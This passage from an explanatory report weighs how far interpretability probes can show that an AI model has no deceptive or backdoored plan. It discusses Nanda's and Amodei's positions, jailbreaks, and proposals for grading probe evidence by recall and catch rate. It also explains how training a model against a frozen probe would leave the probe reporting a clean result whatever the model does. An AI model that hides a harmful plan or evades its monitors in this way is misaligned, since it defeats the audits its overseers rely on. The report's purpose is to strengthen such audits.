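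Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes interviews and career advice, that he had become "a big convert" to probes because they are simple and work. A repost of the conversation, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect any other method to either. The two statements are consistent if probes can catch some deception but can't rule it out.

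By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen because they relate to a safety goal. Such tasks could give auditors the catch rates they lack, provided that success on the proxy carries over to real cases.

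Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more ambitious case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that people can find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them. If researchers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge a model has. He also thinks better interpretability would help with high-stakes uses where people now avoid AI because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour.

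Amodei compares his proposed approach to medical imaging. A doctor may diagnose a disease with an MRI scan, prescribe a drug, and scan again to see whether it is working. In a passage quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), he says tests of this kind will probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

The comparison assumes that the treatment doesn't interfere with the scanner. If developers treat a model by training it against a frozen probe, then use the same probe for the second scan, the result will look good whether or not the treatment worked. Amodei's proposal doesn't require them to reuse the probe. They could keep a separate set of probes for the final test, or fit new ones.

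Nanda and Amodei agree that interpretability is worth investing in, and differ mainly in how much they expect from it. Amodei hopes to block all jailbreaks, or list all of a model's dangerous knowledge, which would require methods that miss very little. Current methods miss a lot, and Anthropic's own risk report on Mythos Preview gave evidence from internals a secondary role. Present evidence therefore supports Nanda's more modest position on showing that a model had no harmful plan, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast about better tools.

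### Proposals for grading the evidence

If a null result can be anything from strong evidence to none, auditors need a way to communicate how strong it is. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose tracing each interpretability claim to the experiments and assumptions it rests on and scoring it accordingly. They open with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods.

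Under their proposal, researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, and gradually turn what they learned into guidelines. Software would link each claim to its supporting claims and use probabilistic logic to estimate how well supported it is, and people would check the result. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark every claim that depended on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Their proposal is partly modeled on GRADE, a framework medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence.

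For the backdoor probe, the claim that there is no harmful plan might depend on a measured catch rate, on the planted cases being realistic, and on the developer not having trained against the probe. If the developer turned out to have trained against it, the claim would lose its support even though the probe's readings hadn't changed. Readers of an ordinary audit report might never learn that the claim depended on this assumption.

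Lan and colleagues offer broad examples rather than a finished standard. These include following a probe with interventions, running the method on random models or scrambled labels, and reporting negative cases. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on such a system before testing it in practice. A numerical score could add to that false sense of rigour because, even if the arithmetic is correct, someone still has to supply the probability that planted plans resemble real ones.

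In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept uses of probes such as comparing how strongly different layers encode a property and checking whether a model has encoded sensitive information. They reject claims to understand a mechanism based on probes alone. They also warn against inferring that a property is absent because a probe has low accuracy, which applies directly when a probe finds no harmful plan.

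The survey also sets six standards for probing studies. Researchers should report control-task baselines, use the simplest adequate probe, test causal relevance with interventions, report trends across layers as well as the best result, distinguish what a model encodes from what it causally uses, and check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. The two proposals aren't fully independent, because Barez, Lan and Oozeer worked on both.

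Most of these standards guard against claiming too much from a successful probe, and the second can make a null result harder to interpret. Success with a simple probe is more convincing, but a simple probe is also more likely to miss a property encoded in a complicated way. An auditor who reports absence should therefore also try more flexible probes, with control tasks to check any signal they find. None of the six standards requires a positive control or a measured miss rate.

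The survey's general framework for evaluating interpretability claims comes closer with completeness, one measure of which is the share of inputs on which changing the identified components has a meaningful effect. Suppose researchers find a circuit for planning backdoors, and disabling it has a meaningful effect in 60% of known cases. In the other 40%, the model may plan using other components, so an inactive circuit would be weak evidence that the model has no plan.

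Lan and colleagues recommend a similar check for sparse autoencoders. A feature that seems to represent a concept can stay inactive in some cases where the concept is present, because another feature has absorbed those cases. They therefore advise measuring the feature's recall, which is the share of relevant cases in which it is active. A probe's recall is its catch rate, and an auditor should report it whenever the probe finds no harmful plan.
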